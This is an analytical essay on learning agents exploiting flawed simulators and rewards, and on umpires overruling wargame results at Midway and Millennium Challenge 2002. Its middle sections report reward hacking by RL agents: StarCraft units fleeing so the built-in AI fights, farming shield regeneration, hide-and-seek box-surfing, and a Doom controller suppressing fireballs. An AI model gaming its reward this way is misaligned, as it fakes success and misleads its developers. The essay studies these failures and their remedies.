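According to The Next Web, DARPA's Javorsek said that the agents might have gained their advantage by "latching onto some weird digital artifact", and that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". In The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020), he also welcomes the agents' violations of safety rules as "exactly what we want", because software could explore tactics that people reject as too risky. The two views are compatible, since the agents could have found both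 neglected tactics and gaps in the simulator.

Banger's habits certainly contributed to his loss. Pilots can't practise shooting from the front, so few of them think of it at the merge. The Aviationist notes that Banger kept manoeuvring for a shot from behind and passed up chances to fire head-on. A pilot who had practised in this simulator for a few weeks might have done better, although the agents' aim would still have been hard to match.

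That aim depended partly on perfect information. Justin Mock, a pilot who commentated on the finals, called it "superhuman", but pointed out that no real aircraft has exact data on its opponent's position. DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the agents' "unrealistic characteristics". It matters a great deal in this scoring model because, at 1,000 feet, a position error of only 20 feet can exceed the cone's tolerance. The simulator included aids meant to give Banger comparable help. A marker in the headset pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and the display flashed red when the opponent was scoring hits.

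Other omissions favoured the human. In the fifth fight, both aircraft turned at 9 g for a long time, but Banger sat in a chair that did not move. The navy commander had once endured 9 g in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds and gone home afterwards to nap. A more realistic simulator would have made this fight harder for the pilot but not for the software.

The commander saw real advantages in the agent's efficient use of speed and altitude and its ability to hold a hard turn. Banger defended the result, saying that after such a defeat it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny trusting the AI's fine control. These skills come from the part of the simulator that modelled reality well. An agent that can keep its nose within a degree of a moving target should be able to aim from behind as well as from the front.

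The head-on attack looks much more like an exploit, at least for a crewed aircraft. It relied on a gun that worked equally well from any angle, and it carried no risk of collision. Nobody has rerun the tournament with these gaps in the simulator fixed, so we can't be sure who would have won. Lockheed's success in fights that lasted beyond the first pass suggests that it could have won the final.

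### From the simulator to the X-62A

The trials were a rehearsal for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that aimed to put such agents into real aircraft. The programme planned to move from simulation to small drones, then to the L-39 jet trainer and finally to the F-16 (Javorsek, 2021, in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*). Each stage would be more realistic than the last, so it would test whether behaviour learned in the simulator worked outside it.

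For the final stage, DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Before the agents could fly it, the engineers had to add things the simulator had lacked. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, Javorsek's successor, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The simulator did not model this damage, so an agent could turn as hard as possible without harming its own aircraft.

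The X-62A's software also had "safety trips", described in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, that kept the aircraft within set flight limits and helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. Javorsek had reportedly expected that getting the contest's software ready for a real F-16 would take ten years, but AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, little more than two years after the finals. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

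That September, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It practised defence first, then attack, and finally nose-to-nose engagements. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, which seems likely, the 2020 formula would give at most 0.11 damage for such a pass, compared with 0.71 for one that continued to 500 feet. These fights therefore left out the closest part of the head-on attack, which had been worth the most damage under that formula.

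The agents broke no training rules during the campaign, and the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could obey the rules that the simulator had lacked. Hefron declined to reveal the results of the dogfights, citing classification, so outsiders can't tell how much of the agents' 2020 advantage survived under those rules.

Some of the artifacts also remained in live flight. Nobody was actually shot at, so hits were still calculated. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, notes that the X-62A's set-up lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. The agents may therefore have kept some form of perfect information, one of their biggest advantages in 2020. Live flight was also slower and put pilots at some risk. An agent could fight billions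 of simulated dogfights in weeks, whereas 21 flights took nine months.

In September 2024, engineers tested a safety filter on the X-62A. The filter steps in when a command would take the aircraft past a set limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that it passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests did not show how an AI agent would behave with the filter. But the filter makes a limit much harder to break than Lockheed's altitude penalty did, because an agent may accept a penalty if breaking the limit earns enough reward.

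In 2026 an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor to fly the X-62A towards other aircraft, completing 27 interceptions in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 with an added control kit. The agency plans to use a group of these aircraft to study combat beyond visual range. It says that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in such combat. Mock dogfights at close range had become routine by September, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

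Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, and its software now flies aircraft with nobody on board. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 the software guided two FQ-44A combat drones through coordinated dogfighting manoeuvres. This changes the case against the head-on attack, because in a collision the attacker would lose a drone and not a pilot. Banger said after the 2020 defeat that an autonomous aircraft taking that shot would be welcome in a real fight. The head-on attack was an exploit for a crewed F-16, but it might be sensible for a drone that is cheap enough to lose and has a gun that can hit from the front.

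## Learned exploits in ground-combat, StarCraft and physics simulators

The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials was a deliberate simplification. In the next four cases, agents exploited gaps the developers had not intended. They drove tanks over impassable ground, let StarCraft II fight for them, used errors in the physics of a hide-and-seek game, and played a version of Doom in which the monsters in some runs never fired.

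### Tanks on impassable ground

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes an "artificial commander" trained at the US Army Research Laboratory. Its Blue force had to cross a wadi (a dry riverbed), defeat the Red force and take certain positions. Units could cross the wadi at only a few points. The researchers built this scenario in both a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

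In early experiments, a fault in the simulator let the agent drive armoured units across terrain that should have been impassable. The paper doesn't say which simulator had the fault, how the researchers repaired it or whether another exploit followed. But both reward functions would have favoured a short cut. In StarCraft II, Blue earned 10 points for crossing the wadi. In OpSim, it lost 0.01 points at every step for each kilometre it was from its goal.

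Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often discover such exploits only after training, when they study the agent's behaviour. The score does not reveal them, because a force that takes an impossible route to its objective scores at least as high as one that uses a proper crossing. Nobody could have watched all the training either, because the StarCraft version ran 12,800 battles a day and the agents needed at least five days to perform satisfactorily.

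### StarCraft agents that let the game fight for them

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used test of teamwork between agents, also based on StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each soldier or vehicle on one side and sees only what is nearby. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy.

Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments the agents received no intermediate rewards for doing damage. The rewards rose, so the team thought the agents were learning to win. When the researchers watched some battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought on the agents' behalf.

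The reward curve looked normal because the units were winning more often. Suppose a win scores 1 and a defeat scores −1, the untrained agents lose every battle, and the built-in AI wins half of its battles against itself. As the agents learn to leave, their average reward climbs from −1 to 0, and a team gradually learning to fight could produce the same curve.

The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. In the normal game, idle units shoot back automatically when an enemy attacks them. The published benchmark also removes this help, so the agents' units do nothing without an order.

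The same project produced another exploit, this time of the reward. To make learning easier, the researchers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health and shields. Some enemy units regain their shields if nobody attacks them for a while, so the agents learned to hold their fire, let the shields recover and shoot again. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a simplified version of the benchmark, gives the scoring formula. Leaving out bonuses, it is:

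reward = 20 × damage done / total enemy health and shields

If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, agents that kill it without letting its shields recover deal 150 points of damage and earn a reward of 20. If they let its shields recover fully three times, they can deal 300 points of damage and earn 40. The researchers patched this exploit, but *SMAClite* notes that regeneration can still push the total reward above 20, so agents may still have some incentive to let shields recover.

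It isn't clear which exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the area after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster says they did so in the first experiments. No single statistic would have caught both exploits. The benchmark's main measure is the share of battles won, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. This measure would reveal a team that recharged the enemy's shields until time ran out, but not one that won by leaving the area, which would score very well.

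### Hide-and-seek with faulty physics

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of AI agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders earned 1 point per step while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and the hiders had the first 40 per cent of each round to prepare.

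The earliest version of the hide-and-seek game had no outer boundary. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The developers enclosed the playing area with walls and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

The hiders then learned a new exploit that involved the walls. When they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. The hiders could also keep ramps from the seekers legitimately, by dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. They had learned this legitimate strategy after about 110 million rounds, and the researchers expected no further strategies.

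By 380 million rounds, however, the seekers had learned to "surf". A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with any agent gripping it, so a seeker could move the box it was standing on.

The researchers kept this rule and reported surfing as one of the game's six stages. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

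Rewards are even less informative here than in StarCraft, because neither team's reward has to change if both improve together. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved. Surfing increased box movement only slightly, and many other things could have caused such an increase. The researchers still had to look at the agents' behaviour, and they expected this to become impractical in larger environments.

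### Changing the environment or penalising the behaviour

Changing the environment can make an exploit impossible, while a penalty, like the one Lockheed's engineers used for low flying, only reduces the agent's reward for using it.

Suppose that the StarCraft researchers had let the built-in AI keep taking over but had deducted 0.5 points whenever the agents left the area. With the same assumptions as before:

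| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Stay and lose every battle | −1 |
| Leave, and let the built-in AI win half | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Stay and win a quarter of battles | −0.5 |

Untrained agents would still do better by leaving. Staying would be better only once they could win more than a quarter of their battles, and they might never learn to win that often if they spent their training outside the area. A penalty of more than 1 point would remove the incentive to leave, but a very large penalty could make the agents avoid the edge of the area even when they had good reason to fight there.

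Other terms in the reward can also offset a penalty. Goecks and colleagues found that their agents would sacrifice units for a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept. They deducted 10 points for each Blue unit lost, but destroying a Red unit earned 10, so trading one for one left the score unchanged. They describe finding the right balance as "non-trivial".

Changing the environment has drawbacks too. The hide-and-seek walls contained the agents but not the ramps. A new rule can also block good solutions along with bad ones. For example, simulators for walking robots usually end a run when the torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers removed this rule, the simulated robot fell over at once and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. The rule had prevented this, but they point out that it can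 also block other workable ways of moving.

Sometimes the reward is at fault even though the environment is correct. Turning off shield regeneration would have stopped the shield exploit, but regeneration is a real part of StarCraft. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that some flaws in a reward have no equivalent in the environment. If a reward depends only on which action the agent chooses, not on its result, no correction to the simulated world can change which strategy scores best.

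A reasonable rule is for developers to change the environment when it misrepresents what it simulates, and to change the reward when it favors the wrong result. Penalties are then a fallback for faults they can detect but can't repair.

### Doom without fireballs

A learned simulator may have no rule for its developers to correct. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a neural network on 10,000 rounds of random play in a level of Doom to predict what would happen next. It then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 steps.

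In early experiments, the controller kept the monsters from firing in some rounds and could make a fireball vanish as it began to form. The network's predictions were unreliable in situations that random play had rarely produced, and training drove the controller towards those situations. The controller could also see the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing a game engine's memory.

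They responded by making the predictions more random, using a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it over 100 rounds of the actual game:

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the learned model | Average steps survived in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
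| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random movement lasted an average of 210 steps in the actual game, slightly longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model. At a setting of 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game. At 1.30, the model was so unpredictable that the controller learned less.

The worst setting scored highest inside the model. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only because they could test in the actual game.

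### Why randomising a simulator can't add what is missing

Raising the temperature resembles a more general remedy, varying the simulator's parameters from one round to the next. Developers might change the friction of the floor, the weight of a box or the range of a gun. Goecks and colleagues say that a training simulator needs to be able to randomise conditions, because this produces more robust agents.

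Averaging an agent's score over many versions of a simulator, each with different parameters, works well against exploits that need a parameter to have an exact value. If an exploit scores 0.90 in one version and 0.10 in nineteen others, its average is only 0.14, so a legitimate strategy that scores 0.60 in every version will beat it. But an exploit that scores 0.90 in all twenty versions will still win.

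Varying a simulator's parameters cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks entirely. In the convoy simulator that lacks engine wear, varying the fuel consumption and the slope of the roads won't make any truck break down. In the Doom model at a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so varying its starting position would not have helped. Raising the temperature helped because the network's training data included fireballs and it could still generate them. Without fireballs in the training data, more randomness would not have made the network simulate them correctly.

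The hide-and-seek results show the same limit. Baker and colleagues compared seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness in the teams, boxes and walls. Agents learned to surf in all three versions with random walls and in none of the four without them. The varied layouts helped the agents learn more sophisticated strategies, and these included the exploit because the faulty rule about pushing was the same in every layout.

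### Exploits in newer learned simulators

Learned simulators have improved a lot since the Doom experiment. *Dreamer 4*, for example, trains an agent to play Minecraft inside a model learned largely from recorded video and actions. Robotics researchers use similar models because tasks such as folding a T-shirt are very hard to simulate with hand-written physics.

Better models have not eliminated the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if one strategy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that, when an agent can choose from a large enough range of strategies, essentially any model whose ranking of strategies differs from the real one is exploitable. A weaker guarantee holds if the agent plans no further ahead than a limit the paper calls the "safe horizon".

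Developers keep correcting the learned simulator as the agent changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed agent reaches. One system in the survey therefore adds the agent's latest runs to the simulator's training data. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a separate model to score how far a predicted sequence has departed from reality, and uses the score to limit how much false predictions harm the agent's training. *RENEW* (2026) uses preference judgements to repair the simulator.

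### Learning agents as simulator testers

After finding the terrain fault, Goecks and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to "detect and strengthen simulators". The designers of Traveller had similarly changed their rules after seeing Eurisko's fleets.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robots in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. They let an agent search their learned simulator for strategies with unrealistically high scores, ran those strategies on the real robot, and retrained the simulator on recordings of what actually happened. For a humanoid robot that had to lift a box by its handle, they repeated this seven times, producing 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data. People wearing virtual-reality headsets also searched the simulators for badly modelled situations.

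Agents make good testers of simulators because they try so many strategies, but an agent that seeks a high score finds only the errors that raise its score. If a simulator wrongly makes a good strategy look bad, the agent will avoid that strategy and the error will go unnoticed.

Rewarding the agent for finding errors of any kind could help with this. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little data. They developed signals that predict where the model will fail and rewarded an agent for going to those places in the real environment to collect more data. As few as 50 real runs were enough to adapt the model to an environment it had not been trained on.

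Both methods require checking the simulator against the real environment. The terrain fault was easy to recognise without such a check because the map already showed that tanks couldn't cross. But if an agent wins a simulated battle because artillery is slightly too accurate, the map won't show the error, and nobody can fight a real battle to check. People with relevant experience then have to judge whether the result is plausible, and they may reject a sound strategy because it is unfamiliar.

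## Overruled results at the Midway war games and Millennium Challenge 2002

The people who judge a wargame's results can also change them. Officers did so in 1942, at the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, and in 2002, during Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American experiment. In both games, the side whose plan was being tested lost ships, and the officers in charge returned some of them to play.

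### The carriers at Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese naval officers rehearsed their plan to capture Midway Atoll. Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, ran the game. In the game, American bombers from the atoll attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away bombing Midway. Okumiya Masatake, an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left Kaga sunk but Akagi only slightly damaged. Kaga reappeared in the next part of the games, which dealt with later invasions in the South Pacific. This account comes from the history of the battle that Okumiya and the pilot Fuchida Mitsuo wrote after the war. A month after the game, American aircraft sank Akagi, Kaga and two other carriers.

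The story usually serves as a warning about vanity. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) says the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they did not want to offend the officers who had planned the battle. Historians have doubted that the ruling mattered much. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly and hit none of them, and the aircraft that sank them came from American carriers. Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to the real result than Okumiya's nine, and Ugaki may have been correcting dice odds that made land-based bombers too accurate. But the game had also shown the carriers under air attack while their own aircraft were committed to the island, a danger worth planning for even if every bomb missed.

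### An experiment with 42 models

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and simulated a war in the Persian Gulf in 2007. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the main purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. Its supporting ideas included effects-based operations and operational net assessment. Effects-based operations meant choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions for their wider effects on the enemy. Operational net assessment used a large database to analyse the enemy as a system and predict its reactions.

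About 13,500 people took part, at 17 simulation sites and nine sites with live troops. The simulated part of the war ran on 42 linked computer models that the armed services had built separately. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), an essay on a naval-history blog, argues that linking so many models almost guarantees strange behaviour.

General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts Van Riper's grievance from a game the year before, when the control cell told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. Officials promised Van Riper that the next game would be honest, and Kernan told the press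 that Red could win.

### Red's first strike

Van Riper assumed that Blue would intercept anything he sent by radio or telephone, so couriers carried his most sensitive messages and airfield towers signaled aircraft with flashing lights instead of radio. His subordinates knew what he wanted and did not need detailed instructions. He described all this in a memo dated 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, which the Pentagon kept secret for 22 years.

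Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming whatever he did, so he decided to strike first. On 26 July he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and saw no reaction from Blue. He attacked the next morning, when a second group of amphibious ships entered the Gulf. In Zenko's account, missiles came from launchers on land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. The U.S. Naval Institute's column adds that Red's boats had moved around the American ships until their presence seemed normal, and that a code word in a broadcast call to prayer signaled them to attack.

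Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. An OODA Loop summary of an article in the newsletter Inside the Pentagon gives 16. The losses were partly a matter of judgement, because a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface ships decided what each missile hit would have done to the ship. Control then ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to the memo, control had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on.

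### Refloating the fleet and restraining Red

Putting the lost ships back into play became known as refloating. Kernan told Zenko that he didn't have much choice. He had live troops waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego to practise forcing their way into enemy territory, and they could not land if the fleet stayed sunk. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours.

Refloating alone did not protect the landings, because Red could still shoot. The memo records how control dealt with this:

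| Date | Situation in the game | What control did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Red's strike has crippled the fleet | Ruled only four ships destroyed |
| 29 July | Red's air defences threaten the landings | Ordered radars switched on for Blue to attack, and off later if that failed |
| 29 July | Red plans to use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invades | Refused permission |
| 5 August | Blue is too weak to take four defended islands | Had the troops on two of them surrender |
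| 5–9 August | Blue can't find Red's commander | Scripted his location each day until Blue killed him in a planned raid |

Zenko reports that Red also could not fire at Blue's transport aircraft. Before the game began, control had banned Red from starting significant attacks between nine at night and nine in the morning. It changed the night rules on 28 July and again on 29 July. The second change let Blue, but not Red, start fights on land at night.

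From 29 July the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and sent orders to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. Blue then destroyed Red's navy and air force and secured the shipping lanes.

### How well the claims about artifacts are documented

Critics of Van Riper say his victory came from faults in the simulation. They make four main claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

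| Claim | Where it comes from | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation put the ships too close to shore | Kernan, at a press briefing | Good for the fault, weaker for its effect |
| The ships' defences were off | Kernan; the memo reports a related fault | Good for the fault, partial for its effect |
| Small boats carried missiles too heavy for them | One analyst, quoted second-hand | Weak |
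| Couriers travelled as fast as radio signals | A blog comment citing unnamed sources | Very weak |

Kernan described the first two faults in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a briefing on 17 September. The live ships had to keep to certain sea lanes to avoid commercial traffic, and when they entered those lanes, the simulation moved their simulated counterparts to match. This put a fleet that would normally have stayed over the horizon just off the enemy's coast, and Red attacked at about that time. The navy complained bitterly that it never fought this way.

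Kernan was in charge and spoke only a month after the game, so the ships very probably did jump. It is less clear that the jump caused the defeat. Kernan had an interest in playing the defeat down, and he told reporters that he had not yet studied how the losses happened. Naval Gazing found no such explanation in the 752-page official report. Van Riper's memo shows that the fleet's position was also artificial in another way. Control had moved Blue's ships into the Gulf before play began without letting Red lay mines or attack them on the way, which protected the ships at first but later left them within Red's reach.

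The defences failed because the navy's simulation was designed for the open sea. In a crowded gulf, the simulated ships began shooting at airliners and merchant vessels, so the operators switched off that part of the model. When asked whether this explained the losses to cruise missiles, Kernan called it "a possibility".

How much it mattered depends on how good the defences would have been. Suppose that Red fired six missiles at each of 19 ships, that two hits were enough to sink one, and that the defences stopped each missile independently of the others:

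| Share of missiles stopped | Average number of ships sunk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 19 |
| 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 90% | 2 |

Excellent defences would have saved most of the fleet, but mediocre ones would hardly have changed the result. The defences would probably have stopped a smaller share of a sudden mass attack, since Red planned to overwhelm them.

The memo describes the closest thing to a real test of whether a fault in the models decided the battle. After the game, an examination of the linked models showed that some of Blue's missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval expert then removed every hit by an air-launched missile from the results. This generously gave Blue a perfect defence against those missiles, but it saved only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, which is good evidence that this particular fault did not decide the battle. However, the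 expert left in the hits from missiles launched on land and at sea, which working defences might also have stopped.

The claim about the boats comes from the naval analyst Stuart Slade. According to Naval Gazing, he says that the boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles and that Van Riper conjured up his forces from nowhere. The blog describes this as plausible but less likely than Kernan's explanation. The memo contradicts the second claim, stating that Red had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted and that the standard for acceptance seemed high. Whether the boats could have carried the missiles depends largely on what type they were. Soviet-designed Komar boats carried two large anti-ship missiles each, but a speedboat could not. OODA Loop's summary describes patrol boats and converted civilian craft firing cruise missiles, whereas Zenko mentions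 only explosives on the speedboats. Van Riper wrote that small boats and similar craft "had minimal effects", so if he was right, removing them would have saved few ships.

Naval Gazing mentions the instant couriers in a reply to a reader, with the caveat that the claim may be untrue. Even if it is true, the first strike may not have depended on instant delivery. A courier who needs three hours can deliver an order the day before, and one code word on the radio can start a planned attack. Slow messages would have hurt Red more in the following days, when it had to react to Blue. The U.S. Naval Institute's column made much the same argument in 2002, that an enemy relying on motorcycles should fall further and further behind an opponent with radios.

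Some artifacts helped Blue. It fired 117 missiles designed to stop ballistic missiles, which by the memo's calculation was 67 more than could have existed in 2007, even on an optimistic schedule. The staff who worked out the effects of Blue's attacks also assumed at first that once Red's other communications were destroyed, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper's people had to brief the staff at length to correct this assumption.

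### Did Red find a real weakness?

On one reading, Van Riper won by exploiting the exercise rather than by outfighting the American navy. He knew roughly when the live troops had to land, which no real enemy would know, and Kernan complained that "he knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". Naval Gazing argues that his attack almost certainly took advantage of the artificial starting conditions, and that he was trying to win what was meant to be an experiment. If so, he was like the officer in the NAVTAG game who used the change in turn length as a missile warning.

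On the other reading, he showed that Blue could miss a large attack by an enemy that stayed off the radio. The strongest support for this comes from Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment and could see both sides' plans. He said that operational net assessment was supposed to let Blue see and know everything, and that "obviously, it failed". He had watched Red prepare its strike while Blue's staff had no idea it was coming, though he thought their commander sensed it. An intelligence summary from before the game had noted that Red seemed to be practising near-simultaneous strikes on a valuable ship.

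The simulation's faults left the fleet in the wrong place with its defences off, which would increase its losses, so neither 16 nor 19 is a trustworthy estimate of what Red's plan would have achieved. But those faults don't explain why the staff ignored the preparations, which were under way before the first missile was launched. Much as at Midway, the number of hits was doubtful but the situation deserved attention. Red probably exploited the simulator, knowingly or not, but it also found a weakness in Blue's intelligence.

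The organisers could have learned more by repeating the attack with the simulated ships back over the horizon and the defences switched on but prevented from firing at civilians. Kernan said at the briefing that simulation made it easy to stop, reset and try again, and Cash said that his team sometimes discussed recreating an event to find out why it had happened. Neither mentions doing so for the loss of the fleet. The retired general Anthony Zinni, a senior mentor at the game, says in Augier and Barrett's interview, *General Anthony Zinni (ret.) on Wargaming Iraq, Millennium Challenge, and Competition*, that the organisers restarted the game and scripted it only after Red won again. A second win would count strongly in Red's favour, but Zinni was speaking many years later, and the other accounts describe a single restart.

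### What a scripted victory can show

Refloating the fleet was reasonable for training. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones quotes Zenko's estimate that a fifth of the participating forces were in live exercises, which could not have gone ahead realistically without the ships. Sending them home on the fourth day would have taught them nothing. Naval Gazing points out that an early Red victory followed by a reset isn't unusual in military exercises.

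Some of the experiment's results also did not depend on Red. Blue's commander used a new communications system to run operations from a C-17 transport aircraft, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders. The connection was lost for only about 15 minutes, while the commander moved to a ship. This fairly tested whether the equipment worked, but not whether it would work under attack.

A test of whether a concept defeats an enemy is different, because the enemy has to be able to win. Suppose that observers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the concept works. If it works, Blue wins 80 per cent of freely played games, and if it doesn't, Blue wins 30 per cent. Now let control overturn some of Blue's defeats. The table shows how confident the observers should be after hearing that Blue won:

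| Share of Blue's defeats overturned | Chance of a reported win if the concept works | Chance of a reported win if it doesn't | Confidence in the concept after a reported win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Half | 90% | 65% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the controllers overturn every defeat, a victory does not change the observers' confidence. Hiding the overturned result is worse, because observers who hear only of a win and think it came from free play raise their confidence to 73 per cent, whereas an honest report of a defeat in free play would lower it to 22 per cent.

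The official report admits, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", but its opening pages call the experiment the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Jones notes that the report describes the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful".

Results from the scripted weeks are hard to use even where they sound specific. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general in charge of Blue's air forces reports that stealth aircraft "kick[ed] down the door" of the enemy's air defences. But Control had been ordering Red to turn its radars on for Blue to attack, so those defences may have posed little obstacle. The memo describes an even clearer case, in which Control's staff gave Blue the intelligence for a planned raid on a terrorist group, and Blue's commander then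 presented the plan as a success for operational net assessment. The raid was linked to the assessment's database only later, by working backwards.

Joint Forces Command did not treat every concept as proven. Zenko writes that officials told the press all 11 major concepts had been validated, but by September Kernan was recommending only two of his four main ones. He said that effects-based operations and the tools for operational net assessment were not ready. Cash said he doubted the assessment method partly because it had not predicted Red's first strike, which came before most of the scripting.

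### Keeping the original result

Game organisers sometimes have to overrule a result, because live troops can't wait and simulators break. They can still preserve what the game has shown if they keep the original result, write down at the time why they are changing it, and report both versions. Van Riper's memo lists the expert's verdict on each ship next to control's, so a reader can see where they differ. The expert could correct for the faulty missile defence because the original hits were still on file.

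The reason matters as much as the result. People involved in Millennium Challenge have given at least four for refloating the fleet or reining in Red:

- Blue needed enough ships to continue.
- The live landings had to go ahead.
- The attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war, as an adjudicator ruled according to Jones.
- Red was acting out of character, as Kernan told Van Riper.

Blue's need for ships and the timetable for the landings have no bearing on whether the attack was realistic, so if those were the reasons for overruling the result, the original defeat would still count as evidence. If the attack could not have happened, or this enemy would never have chosen it, the result itself is in doubt. That calls for a repeat with the fault corrected, or at least an argument that others can examine. The reasons given for banning sarin also mixed practical constraints with doubts about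 realism. Kernan explained that real troops would have waited for the chemicals to clear, and that the schedule left no time. The exercise director had told Van Riper that using sarin didn't fit his character, and when Red asked again, control replied that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the game. A record made at the time would have made it harder to change the explanation afterwards, though it would not have settled who was right.

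Organisers who record each change, as some wargamers log their assumptions, can also tell which later results still count. The script did not affect the test of communications from the C-17, but it did affect the capture of the four islands, because the troops on two of them surrendered on control's orders. Zinni recalls Van Riper making a simpler request, that a scripted game be announced as one, but the organisers refused.

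Recording all this takes little work, but publishing it can embarrass the sponsor. Van Riper himself marked his memo secret, gave six copies to senior leaders and heard nothing back. At the September briefing, Kernan would not commit to releasing it. Jones requested it in 2013, and the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) describes how getting a partly censored copy took eleven years and involved five agencies.

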